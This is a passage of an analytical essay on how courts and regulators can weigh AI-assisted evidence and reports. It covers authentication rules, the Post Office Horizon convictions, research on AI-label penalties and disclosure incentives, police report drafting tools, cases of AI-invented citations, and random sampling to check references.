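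Acknowledged evidence is output that a party admits came from AI, and the main concern is its reliability, as in draft Rule 707. Unacknowledged evidence is AI material that someone presents as an authentic record, which Rule 901(c) addresses. Indirect evidence, which has no counterpart in the American drafts, covers documents such as witness statements and expert reports that a person prepared with AI's help. The council treats such a document as the evidence of the person who adopts it, so the main concern is accountability. Judges should ask whether that person reviewed the text, can explain the factual basis for each statement, and can separate their own knowledge from what the software wrote.

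These questions are useful for any mixed-origin document because nobody has to establish which words a machine produced. An inspector can show that she has something to report by describing the valve, the test and the reading, but not by merely repeating the sentence in her statement, even if she typed every word of it. The method requires a signatory to question, so it offers little help with an anonymous letter.

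The council also tells judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions. If a witness testifies only that she received a video from someone else, the judge may still admit it but give it less weight and look harder at where it came from. The council cites the 2025 Ontario case *R. v. Cheng*, where the court did not reject electronic records just because someone could have manipulated them, but accepted that the possibility called for care in weighing them. In *R. v. Medow*, another 2025 Ontario case, the court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was fake.

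Ontario may soon make some of this binding procedure in civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

### England's presumption that computers work

The courts in *Amyda* and *Medow* could reasonably expect a party alleging a fake to produce some evidence of it. That expectation is much less fair when the other side holds all the records, as the English prosecutions of people who ran local post offices showed.

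Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer records inadmissible in English criminal cases unless the party offering them showed that the machine had been working properly. This was not hard to show. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from the following year. That left the common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

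At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon had faults that could make a branch's accounts show false shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon's reliability at her trial in 2010, but the jury convicted her and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

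In a 2019 civil case brought by hundreds of sub-postmasters, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

The presumption did not cause all of this, since the Post Office also withheld information it had a duty to disclose. But the presumption made that information decisive, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon was faulty, and the people with that evidence worked for the Post Office and Fujitsu.

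Treating a system as reliable means assuming its false-report rate is zero. When wrongdoing is rare, even a small false-report rate can mean that most of the people implicated are innocent. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal from their branches in a year and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in 1% of the honest branches. It would report about 120 shortfalls, about 100 of them in honest branches. If courts heard each case alone, the shortfalls would also look like separate pieces of evidence, although one faulty program had produced most of them.

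The 2024 statute addressed the convictions but did not change the presumption. The presumption still applied in England and Wales in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it for criminal cases. That consultation closed in April 2025. Lawyers who want to rely on the presumption should check whether Parliament has changed it since.

Draft Rule 901(c) could repeat part of the English mistake. A defendant would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the court looked into it, even though the prosecution might hold the original file and its logs. The draft would be fairer if a judge could order the proponent to hand those over before deciding whether the defendant had met his burden.

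### What a gate does that a discount does not

Rules of admissibility either let a document in or keep it out. The tenant's letter from earlier, in which a landlord seems to admit that his boiler has no safety certificate, shows how much this differs from giving a document less weight the more doubtful it is. This example assumes that a genuine letter would settle the question and that a forged one would leave the probability at 20%, where it was before.

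| Chance that the letter is genuine | Probability of no certificate, properly discounted | If the judge excludes the letter | If she admits it and the jurors believe it completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 20% | 100% |
| 45% | 56% | 20% | 100% |
| 55% | 64% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 92% | 20% | 100% |

The letter should count only slightly more if it is 55% likely to be genuine than if it is 45% likely. But a judge who admits items that are more likely than not genuine would exclude it at 45% and admit it at 55%, which could move the jurors from 20% to 100%.

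The gate still has a good defense. In every row, this judge's ruling leaves the jurors closer to the properly discounted figure than the opposite ruling would. So if jurors believe everything they see, a more-likely-than-not test is the best yes-or-no rule, but the better they are at discounting, the more information it wastes. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that people tend to trust fake images and audio but doubt genuine text. A strict gate therefore makes more sense for images and audio than for documents, where it would exclude some genuine letters that jurors already tend to undervalue.

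A gate also wastes evidence when several doubtful documents support the same conclusion. Two letters like the one in the 45% row, written independently by different tenants, would together raise the probability to about 87%. A judge who tested each letter alone would exclude both, and the jurors' probability would stay at 20%.

Judges can refuse to admit evidence until a party produces the records behind it, whereas jurors who doubt the evidence can only give it less weight. In the Post Office prosecutions, a judge who refused to admit printouts from the Horizon accounting system until the Post Office handed over Fujitsu's error logs might have found out why money seemed to be missing.

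## What happens when readers mark down anything labelled as AI

Jurors who learn that an AI system helped write a witness statement may trust the statement less, even if every word is accurate. Inspectors and analysts may react the same way to a report with an AI label. Researchers measure this reaction by showing people the same text and changing only the stated author.

### Experiments with identical text

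When people judge the text itself, the penalty for an AI label is usually small. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, had 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated it 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were slightly less interested in the policy, but supported it about as much as the other readers did. The penalty was much smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so some of it may fade as people get used to the technology.

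Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true, in either the original wording or ChatGPT's. An AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 2.7 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or ChatGPT had written it. A "false" label lowered them by 9.3 points. Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

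Other experiments found no clear effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the argument raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to that gain or to how accurate people thought the message was. A small penalty is still possible, since the gap between the AI and human labels could have been as large as 2.9 points. Calling the AI an expert may also have reduced any penalty.

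The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation, with 33,801 participants. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but the size of the effect varied widely.

People react more strongly when they judge the person who used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), a university news article. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it.

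That last result conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, in which the penalty disappeared when they explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. The results may differ because someone reading a headline wants to know whether it is true, while a client is partly paying for the designer's own effort. Schilke and Reimann think AI makes work seem less legitimate because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. Readers of a signed inspection report could react in both ways, since they are judging both the claim and the signatory.

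Suspicion may also depend on the surrounding documents. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written text less when they believe they are reading a mix of human and machine writing. Most regulators' files now contain such a mix.

None of these experiments asked officials to make a real decision, and lower ratings may not lead to different decisions. In two of them, the label had no measurable effect on people's views of the policy. An official could therefore believe she has discounted an AI-drafted report and still be persuaded by it.

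### When the label predicts error

Lower ratings for identical text labelled as AI don't prove that readers are prejudiced. The participants couldn't have known that researchers had assigned the labels at random. In ordinary life an AI label might signal more mistakes, and a reader who can't check a claim should take that into account. She will then trust all labelled claims less, including the true ones, because she can't tell which are false. Whether she is right to do so depends on how often labelled documents are wrong.

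In the valve example, the regulator is right to be 91% confident in an inspector's "tested" entry but only 67% confident in the drafting tool's, because the tool makes far more false entries.

Suppose an inspector tests a valve, has a chatbot write the entry from her notes and checks it. If she and the chatbot have the same error rates as the officer and model in the depot example, the ratio is 9.0 and the probability 90%. A regulator who sees the "AI" label and applies the drafting tool's ratio of 2 will estimate 67%. About one point of the reduction is justified, and the other 23 are a penalty unrelated to accuracy.

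An agency can work out how much to discount reports labeled as AI by comparing the error rates of labeled and unlabeled reports it has already checked. If 10 in 100 of each kind were wrong, the label is no reason to trust a report less. The two groups should contain similar claims, because staff may use AI mainly for routine reports that are easier to get right.

### When hiding AI use pays

A penalty unrelated to accuracy also changes what authors do. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested AI-generated public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing the use of AI at the start made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. Disclosing it only afterward made readers trust the source less. Readers who were told nothing about AI did not suspect it, so an author who kept quiet would probably have avoided both penalties.

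Writers who don't disclose that they used AI can even benefit from it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had British adults write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. They judged the writers to be more confident, better educated and better informed when the writers had used AI.

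An invented example shows when disclosure pays. An inspector has carried out a genuine inspection and used a chatbot to write it up. Her report earns her 100 points of credibility if readers think she wrote it alone and 80 if she discloses the chatbot. If she hides it and someone exposes her, she keeps only 50. Let d be the probability of exposure:

disclose: 80

conceal: 100 × (1 − d) + 50 × d = 100 − 50d

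Disclosing gives her the higher expected score when 80 is more than 100 − 50d, which means d must be above 40%. In general, d has to exceed the points she loses by disclosing divided by the points she loses if exposed. Penalties such as fines or suspensions add to her loss from exposure.

| Points lost by disclosing | Points lost if exposed | Detection rate above which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
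| 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 20 | 500 | 4% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 5 | 125 | 4% |

The better detector flagged only 4% of the disguised texts that Karr and colleagues tested. At that rate, the inspector would need to lose 500 points if exposed, five times what the report was worth to her. If AI polish also raised the value of an undisclosed report to 110 points, the 40% in the first row would become 50%.

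Reducing the penalty for disclosure from 20 points to 5 has the same effect on the inspector's choice as making the penalty for exposure four times as large, and it is fairer to honest authors. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the disclosure penalty could be smaller in workplaces where AI use is normal. They also think the threat of exposure can make mandatory disclosure work if organizations enforce it strictly. Some US states now require disclosure of AI use in police reports, but a mandate doesn't change the author's calculation if nobody checks.

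If most authors who use AI don't disclose it, a missing label means little. Suppose 500 of 1,000 reports were written with AI help. If 90% of those authors disclose it, only 50 of the 550 unlabeled reports involved AI, or 9%. If 10% disclose it, the figure is 450 of 950, or 47%, which is close to the 50% rate among all reports.

Labeled reports may even come to be the better ones, for example if the 50 authors who disclose check their drafts while the other 450 sign theirs without reading them. With the depot example's error rates, the labeled reports would then have a likelihood ratio of 9.0, while the unlabeled ones, including the 500 that people wrote unaided, would average 7.9. A reader who marked down only labeled reports would be discounting the stronger evidence.

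### The liar's dividend

General doubt also helps people who want to discredit genuine evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an official did or did not take a bribe, and then hears a recording of him taking one. If she believes that forgers produce such recordings of 1 in 100 innocent officials, the recording can raise her probability that he took the bribe to at most 99%. If she believes they do it to 1 in 5, it can raise that probability to at most 83%. A guilty official therefore benefits when she thinks forgery is more common, without having to show that anything is wrong with the recording.

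Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. Some of these responses stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, and others blamed political opponents.

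After written reports, both kinds of response increased support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people opposing the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. Some of the gain may therefore come from denying the story, regardless of what the public thinks about fakes. For video, only one of four tests found a gain.

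The evidence that the claims changed what people believed is less clear. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fifth used a more direct question, whether the politician had really made the remarks, and the share who thought so fell from 44% to 36% or 35%. Trust in the media generally did not fall, so there is little sign that each false claim makes the next one easier. The experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before convincing fake video became easy to make, and the advantage of video may have shrunk since. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, adds that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

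Courts have begun to face the same tactic. The Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025) arose from a police officer's traffic stop of another motorist. According to the Canadian Technology Law Association's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the charges against the accused included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one. The officer's body camera and car camera had recorded the encounter. The accused suggested that the footage had been altered or was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

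*Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) reports that Justice Brock Jones accepted, without requiring proof, that realistic deepfakes are widespread and can be "highly deceptive". But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this footage to incriminate the accused. He also warned that courts must not let the hearing on authenticity become meaningless as fakes improve.

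The judge was right to separate the two questions. The existence of deepfakes is a reason to examine recordings carefully, but it isn't evidence that this recording is fake. Two cameras make tampering harder, since a forger would have to alter both recordings consistently. They offer weaker protection against the conspiracy the accused alleged, because the police controlled both cameras.

*Medow* seems typical of Canadian cases so far. In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the litigator Emily Hazlett said that the few reported cases have mostly involved attacks on credible evidence. She cautioned that this is "false comfort", because nobody detects a successful deepfake. Judges would therefore be wrong to conclude that claims of fakery are always tactical.

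### Who pays for false suspicion

When someone falsely disputes the authenticity of a genuine document, the person relying on it suffers first. Merminod and colleagues point out that resolving such allegations takes money and time. A company can hire an expert to defend its records, but a tenant with one letter from her landlord may have to give up. An anonymous complainant can't reply at all, and if an inspector ignores a genuine complaint about a blocked fire exit, the people who work there bear the risk.

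Writers who used no AI are also penalised when readers or software wrongly judge their work to be AI-written. The heavy sanctions in the payoff example would make this worse. If exposure means losing 500 points and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human reports, each inspector who writes her own reports loses 5 points per report on average. One free detector in the study by Park and colleagues wrongly flagged 25% of academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. At that rate the average loss would be 125 points, more than the report was worth. An agency that treats a flag as proof could therefore make it irrational for some honest people to file reports.

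People who write in a second language are also among those who stand to gain most from using AI. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker. It also helped weaker writers most, raising perceived confidence by 18 points on a 100-point scale for people whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident, compared with about 3 for those who already sounded confident. The participants were members of the British public writing about politics, so the effect on second-language writers' reports could be larger or smaller.

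For such a writer, AI can remove a disadvantage that had nothing to do with accuracy, and marking down her work for the AI label creates a new one. A careful reader still has some reason for concern, because an AI rewrite may make an unsure witness sound certain. Writers didn't reliably prevent this. They edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time, and warning them about distortions made no reliable difference. An agency could ask for the writer's first version, in whatever language she wrote it, and compare the two, which would be fairer than discounting her report because its English is too good.

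### The case for a blanket discount

There are still serious arguments for a blanket discount. An agency that receives 5,000 reports a month can't investigate how people drafted each one, but it can apply a single rule to every labelled report with almost no effort. The rule is also consistent, whereas officials who judge each report individually may be more forgiving of authors they know or arguments they like. It might discourage careless use of AI too, since anyone who wants full credit has to do their own writing. And a reader who knows nothing else about a labelled report should assume it is as reliable as the average one, which amounts to a blanket discount.

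The last argument is correct if the agency has measured the average. Suppose half the people who sign labeled reports check the drafts first, half sign without reading them, and the error rates are those in the depot example. The average ratio is then 7.4. Starting from even odds, the agency would put every labeled claim at 88%, but the correct figures are 90% for checked drafts and 86% for unread ones. Such small errors would rarely justify investigating each report. But if the agency guesses that AI reports deserve a ratio of 2, it will put them all at 67% and disregard a lot of good evidence.

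Deterrence is the weakest argument for the discount. Authors who check their drafts get the same discount as those who don't, so the rule gives nobody a reason to check. They can avoid the discount by giving up AI or by hiding it, and hiding it is easier if detection is rare. The rule also treats authors inconsistently, because it discounts labeled reports but gives full credit to authors who conceal the same use of AI.

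A better rule would start with a measured average discount and let authors reduce it by showing evidence of their own work, such as notes made at the scene. Careful authors would then get credit for checking their reports and lose less by disclosing that they used AI. The agency would have to review the notes, but only for reports where a smaller discount could change its decision. The average discount is probably good enough for sorting routine reports into those that need a visit now and those that can wait a week.

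## How oversight bodies can review AI-assisted reports

An agency needs to know how often AI-assisted reports are wrong before it can set a measured discount for them. Police departments seem well placed to find this out, because a senior officer normally reads each report and approves it or sends it back. That review matters because, as Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the police report is often the only official record of an incident, and it affects pretrial detention and plea bargains.

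### What police supervisors noticed

Some US police departments use Axon's Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft narrative that the officer edits and signs. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tested whether supervisors notice the difference between these reports and ones written without the tool. They recruited 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to the ACLU, but the supervisors didn't know which.

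The reviewers' guesses were no better than chance. They approved about 22% of each kind of report, and the overall quality scores showed no difference. But they rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate (p = .038). If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. Adams estimates that the tool lowers a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th for perceived accuracy.

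That is moderate evidence, because the supervisors rated six qualities, and if the six comparisons were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one gap this large about a fifth of the time. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, but the same people rated the same reports each time, so these aren't six separate findings. Perceived accuracy is also only a stand-in for actual accuracy, and checking that would require comparing each report with the footage.

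The result for completeness matters more for oversight. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports less complete but approved them just as often, so their approval is poor evidence that a report contains what the officer saw. Draft One works from a transcript, so its draft lacks anything the officer saw but nobody said aloud. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), from the podcast Just Science, the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn gives the example of a person who sweats and keeps looking around while answering questions.

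Axon's own study was more favorable. In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts rated 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that officers had edited from a Draft One draft, again without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the Draft One narratives scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two groups scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not rate accuracy, yet Axon credits its calibration of the tool with keeping the narratives "factual and reliable".

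Both studies are consistent with a tool that tidies the prose without improving the facts. They differ on readability, with Axon concluding that Draft One's language is more accessible, while Adams and colleagues found in their text analysis that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read. For a reviewer, readability matters less than the facts. Adams says on the podcast that he has never seen an officer get into trouble in cross-examination over a misspelled word, but that officers often get into trouble over wrong or missing facts.

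Users' impressions of the tool are also a poor guide. *No Man's Hand* (2024), an earlier randomized trial by Adams's team, found that Draft One saved no writing time, although about half the officers thought it had. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a similar drafting system whose users said it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. Their estimate could be wrong in the same way. An agency has to time the work and check the facts itself, or have someone else do it. About three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so for most agencies a state body or a university would be a more realistic tester.

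### What California's law lets a reviewer check

Anyone reviewing an AI-assisted report needs records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, studied documents from police agencies that use Draft One and found that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report AI wrote. California responded to the spread of such tools with SB 524 (Penal Code section 13663), which since January 2026 has required police agencies to have a policy on AI-assisted reports and keep certain records.

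| Duty | What a reviewer can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The report names every AI program used and carries a standard notice | Compare the error rates of labeled and unlabeled reports | Whether unlabeled reports involved AI |
| The officer signs to confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true | Question a named person | How carefully the officer reviewed it |
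| The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report | See what changed between the draft and the final version | Who suggested each change and why |
| The agency keeps an audit trail that identifies the person who used AI and any footage | Compare the report with the recording | What instructions the AI system received |

The retained draft is probably the most useful of these records. Axon's study includes a sample draft about a traffic stop, with brackets marking details missing from the audio, such as how the officer determined the driver's speed. If the signed report says "radar" there, the reviewer knows the officer added the word and can ask for the radar record. If the officer deleted the bracket without filling it in, the reviewer knows which detail is missing. When an officer signs a draft almost unchanged, the draft may have been good or the officer may not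 have read it. Comparing a few such reports with the footage would show which is more common.

The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This presumably keeps a lawyer from presenting a machine's mistake as the earlier account of the officer who corrected it.

The legislature narrowed the audit trail requirement before passing the bill, according to its own analysis, *SB 524* (2025). Vendors add hidden instructions to the officer's material before a language model writes the report, and Adams objects that California did not require anyone to disclose them. He thinks officers should want to know what those instructions are. The law also covers only systems that draft from camera recordings or dictated reports, so it probably doesn't apply when an officer pastes typed notes into an ordinary chatbot.

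### The officer who asked for a tear-jerker

An English case shows how much a reviewer can learn from the instructions given to an AI tool. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided on September 22, 2026. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells a sentencing judge how a crime affected someone. He asked for the "most impactful" statement, one that would place the offense in the higher harm category of the sentencing guideline, and said his goal was "to achieve the highest sentence".

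The statement drew on what the victim had said, but it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge recognized this and relied only on facts the victim had actually recounted, namely that the offender wore a balaclava and that she feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore left the 44-month sentence in place. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said nobody should rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case. Dolan and Hill note that officers may properly write out a witness's account for her to read and adopt. In their view, the wrong was corrupting the evidence, which the officer happened to do with AI.

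A reviewer who traced each fact back to the interview might have found little to object to, because the slant came from which facts were included and how they were worded. The prompt revealed the slant, but a law like California's would not have required the police to keep the prompt.

Forces in England and Wales have since been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, recommended that factual witnesses declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements, as Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports. This declaration gives the court someone to hold responsible, but it would have limited value in a case like *Gibson*, because a victim who never saw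 the officer's prompt could sign it in good faith.

### Seven footnotes in a health policy

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services told applicants for teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. The funding notices cited seven articles to support this. Two county governments and two nonprofit organizations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked the articles up. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she reported that two appeared to be invented. Three others had real authors but named journals that had never published them, and the closest real articles did not support the department's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, though the department had cited it on adolescents' decisions.

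Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the department's claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". In the accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, he barred the department from implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling.

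Crosscheck overstates a judge's ruling when it says he "found" the policy to be built on citations that don't exist. He ruled at a preliminary stage and did not determine whether AI produced the citations. He also had other reasons to think the policy was probably unlawful, including its vague terms and the weak evidence for teaching only abstinence.

Talmor was working for the department's opponents, which would call for some caution on a matter of opinion but hardly matters here, because anyone can search for an article. Only two of the seven citations went unchallenged, so checking any three would have turned up at least one bad one. Either nobody at the department checked three, or nobody acted on the results.

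A second review doesn't help if the reviewer simply relies on the first. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a child, and her written reasons referred three times to an appeal ruling that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the error was discovered only after the child's lawyers received the document in October. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the mistake had not changed the outcome. If the chief prosecutor relied on her written reasons without looking up the ruling, he passed on her mistake.

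### Splitting, sorting and tracing

These cases suggest that a regulator can start by splitting a report into single claims, because one sentence may contain several. Suppose a plant's safety manager signs an annual report that an AI system drafted from logs, inspection notes and sensor data. The sentence "After staff tested valve 14 on March 3 and found no leak, the manager approved the restart" contains a test, a date, a finding and an approval, and each could be false while the others are true.

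The reviewer sorts the report's claims into those she can check and those she has to take on trust, and identifies the record that would support each one.

| Claim in the report | Can she check it? | Where she would look |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff tested valve 14 on March 3" | Yes | The test rig's log |
| "Average pressure was 6.2 bar" | Yes | The sensor data, by recalculating |
| "The standard requires a yearly test" | Yes | The text of the standard |
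| "The night crew seemed rushed" | No | The inspector's notes, and the inspector |
| "No serious incidents occurred" | Only by searching everything | The complete incident log |
| "The plant is well run" | No | The reasons given, and whoever formed the opinion |

The fifth claim is easy to misjudge because it reads like an ordinary fact, though no single record supports it. A drafting tool could write it after reading only half the log.

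Tracing means following each checkable claim to a record that existed before the draft. The regulator needs to know that the record exists, that it supports the claim, and that another AI tool didn't write it from the same material. Two of the health department's citations pointed to records that didn't exist, and three pointed to records that didn't support the claim. If she finds no record for a claim, she adds it to those she has to take on trust.

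A reviewer should look first at a report's figures, dates and sources, because headings and layout don't show whether it will pass. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI drafts with professional situation reports, the updates that aid organizations issue during a disaster. On Cyclone Idai, drafts prompted with a list of expected topics covered them about as fully as the professional reports did. But for Idai and two hurricanes, exact matching found only 5% to 11% of the same day's official figures in the drafts, though the true share may be higher because exact matching misses rounded figures. The drafts also stated their date and issuing organization less often than the professional reports did.

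Software could do part of the tracing. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that each drafted statement in a scan report link to its source, such as a measurement, an earlier report, an AI model's output or a finding that the radiologist has confirmed. The system would flag statements with no support. This would save a reviewer a lot of searching, but the drafting tool's links could be wrong, so she would still have to check some of them.

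### How many references to check

If the plant's report cites 400 records, the regulator probably can't open them all. She can number the references and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check, because picking by eye would favor references that look odd, and a fabricated one may look normal. The manager shouldn't know in advance which ones she will check.

If a share p of the references is false and she checks n of them, the probability that she finds at least one false reference is:

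1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a report's references are false and a reviewer checks 59 of them at random, the chance that all 59 are good is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false reference.

| Share of references that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

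The formula assumes an unlimited number of references, so it slightly overstates how many she needs to check. If 3 of a report's 60 references are false, 38 checks are enough. If a report has only seven references, she should check them all.

The 2025 "MAHA Report" on children's health shows what the method would achieve. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a HealthDay story reposted by OrthoAtlanta, describes the Washington Post's review of the report. The report's first version had 522 scientific footnotes, and at least 21 of them (about 4%) linked to dead pages. A random sample of 59 footnotes would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one of those links. Reviewers would need to search further for each dead link they found, because the reference may be sound and its page may have moved. However, the Post did find that several of the cited studies don't exist.

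If reviewers check 59 references and find none false, the rate of false references in the report is probably below 5%. A report with 400 references could still contain more than a dozen.

The number of false references is also evidence of how careful the signatory was. Suppose careful managers leave 0.5% of references false and careless ones leave 5%, and the regulator thinks this manager equally likely to be either. If all 59 references she checks are correct, the odds are about 15 to 1 that he was careful. If exactly one is false, the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 that he was careful, because even a careful manager has a fair chance of one false reference among 59. If two are false, the odds are about 7 to 1 that he was careless. These figures treat all errors alike, but an invented record is much stronger evidence of carelessness than a wrong page number, so she should note what kind of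 error she finds.

### What a clean sample misses

Random checks are poor at finding one important error. If one of the 400 claims is false and it concerns the valve that prevents an explosion, 59 random checks have only a 15% chance of including it. The regulator should first check every claim that could change her decision, and then sample the rest.

Sampling the references also can't reveal what the report leaves out. Suppose the plant ran 40 pressure tests, 6 failed, and the report describes only 12 of the successful ones. Checking all 12 references would find nothing wrong, because each is genuine. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to start from the records and check whether the report reflects them. If she draws 15 of the 40 tests at random from the rig's log, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Financial auditors test in both directions for the same reason.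 The method needs a complete log that the report's author can't edit.

AI-assisted drafts seem to need this second kind of check. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) evaluated AI-assisted summaries for two applications to begin testing new drugs in people. Reviewers scored the drafts above 89% for correctness and found no critical errors, but the drafts were weaker on emphasis, incomplete in places, and three to five times too long. Checking a sample of their references might have turned up no errors even if the most important toxicology result did not appear until page 90.

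Slanted wording is the hardest problem to catch by sampling. The statement in *Gibson* used a real interview, and a reviewer can detect the slant only by comparing the statement with the interview or seeing the prompt. An oversight body can require agencies to keep prompts and first drafts, since storing text costs very little. Before reading a report, its reviewers can also read a few source documents in full and write down what they expect a fair summary to include.

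### Questions for the signatory

The regulator depends on the manager for the claims she has to take on trust, so she should talk to him. One question in the Canadian guidance for judges is whether a witness can separate their own knowledge from what the software wrote. She can test this by asking the manager to describe the inspection before he rereads the report. She might then ask about something that isn't in it, such as who else was present or what he did when a reading looked wrong. He can usually answer at least one of these questions if he was there, but not if he only read the draft.

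A reviewer should question officers about their reports soon after they sign them. On the podcast, Adams argues that officers will remember less of an incident as they review reports instead of writing them, because writing is a way of thinking. He left police patrol work almost ten years ago and can't remember some incidents that friends mention, because he never wrote about them. An officer's failure to recall details a year later is therefore weak evidence that he never saw them, and weaker still if a tool drafted his report. An agency would learn much more by questioning a few randomly chosen officers within a week of signing.

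Quinn's worst case is an officer who tells a court that he doesn't know, because the AI wrote the report and he signed it. To make this less likely, Adams recommends that officers first write an outline or dictate their own account, then have the tool turn it into prose, and then edit every sentence. This also gives reviewers notes that predate the machine's wording.

### How much doubt a decision can bear

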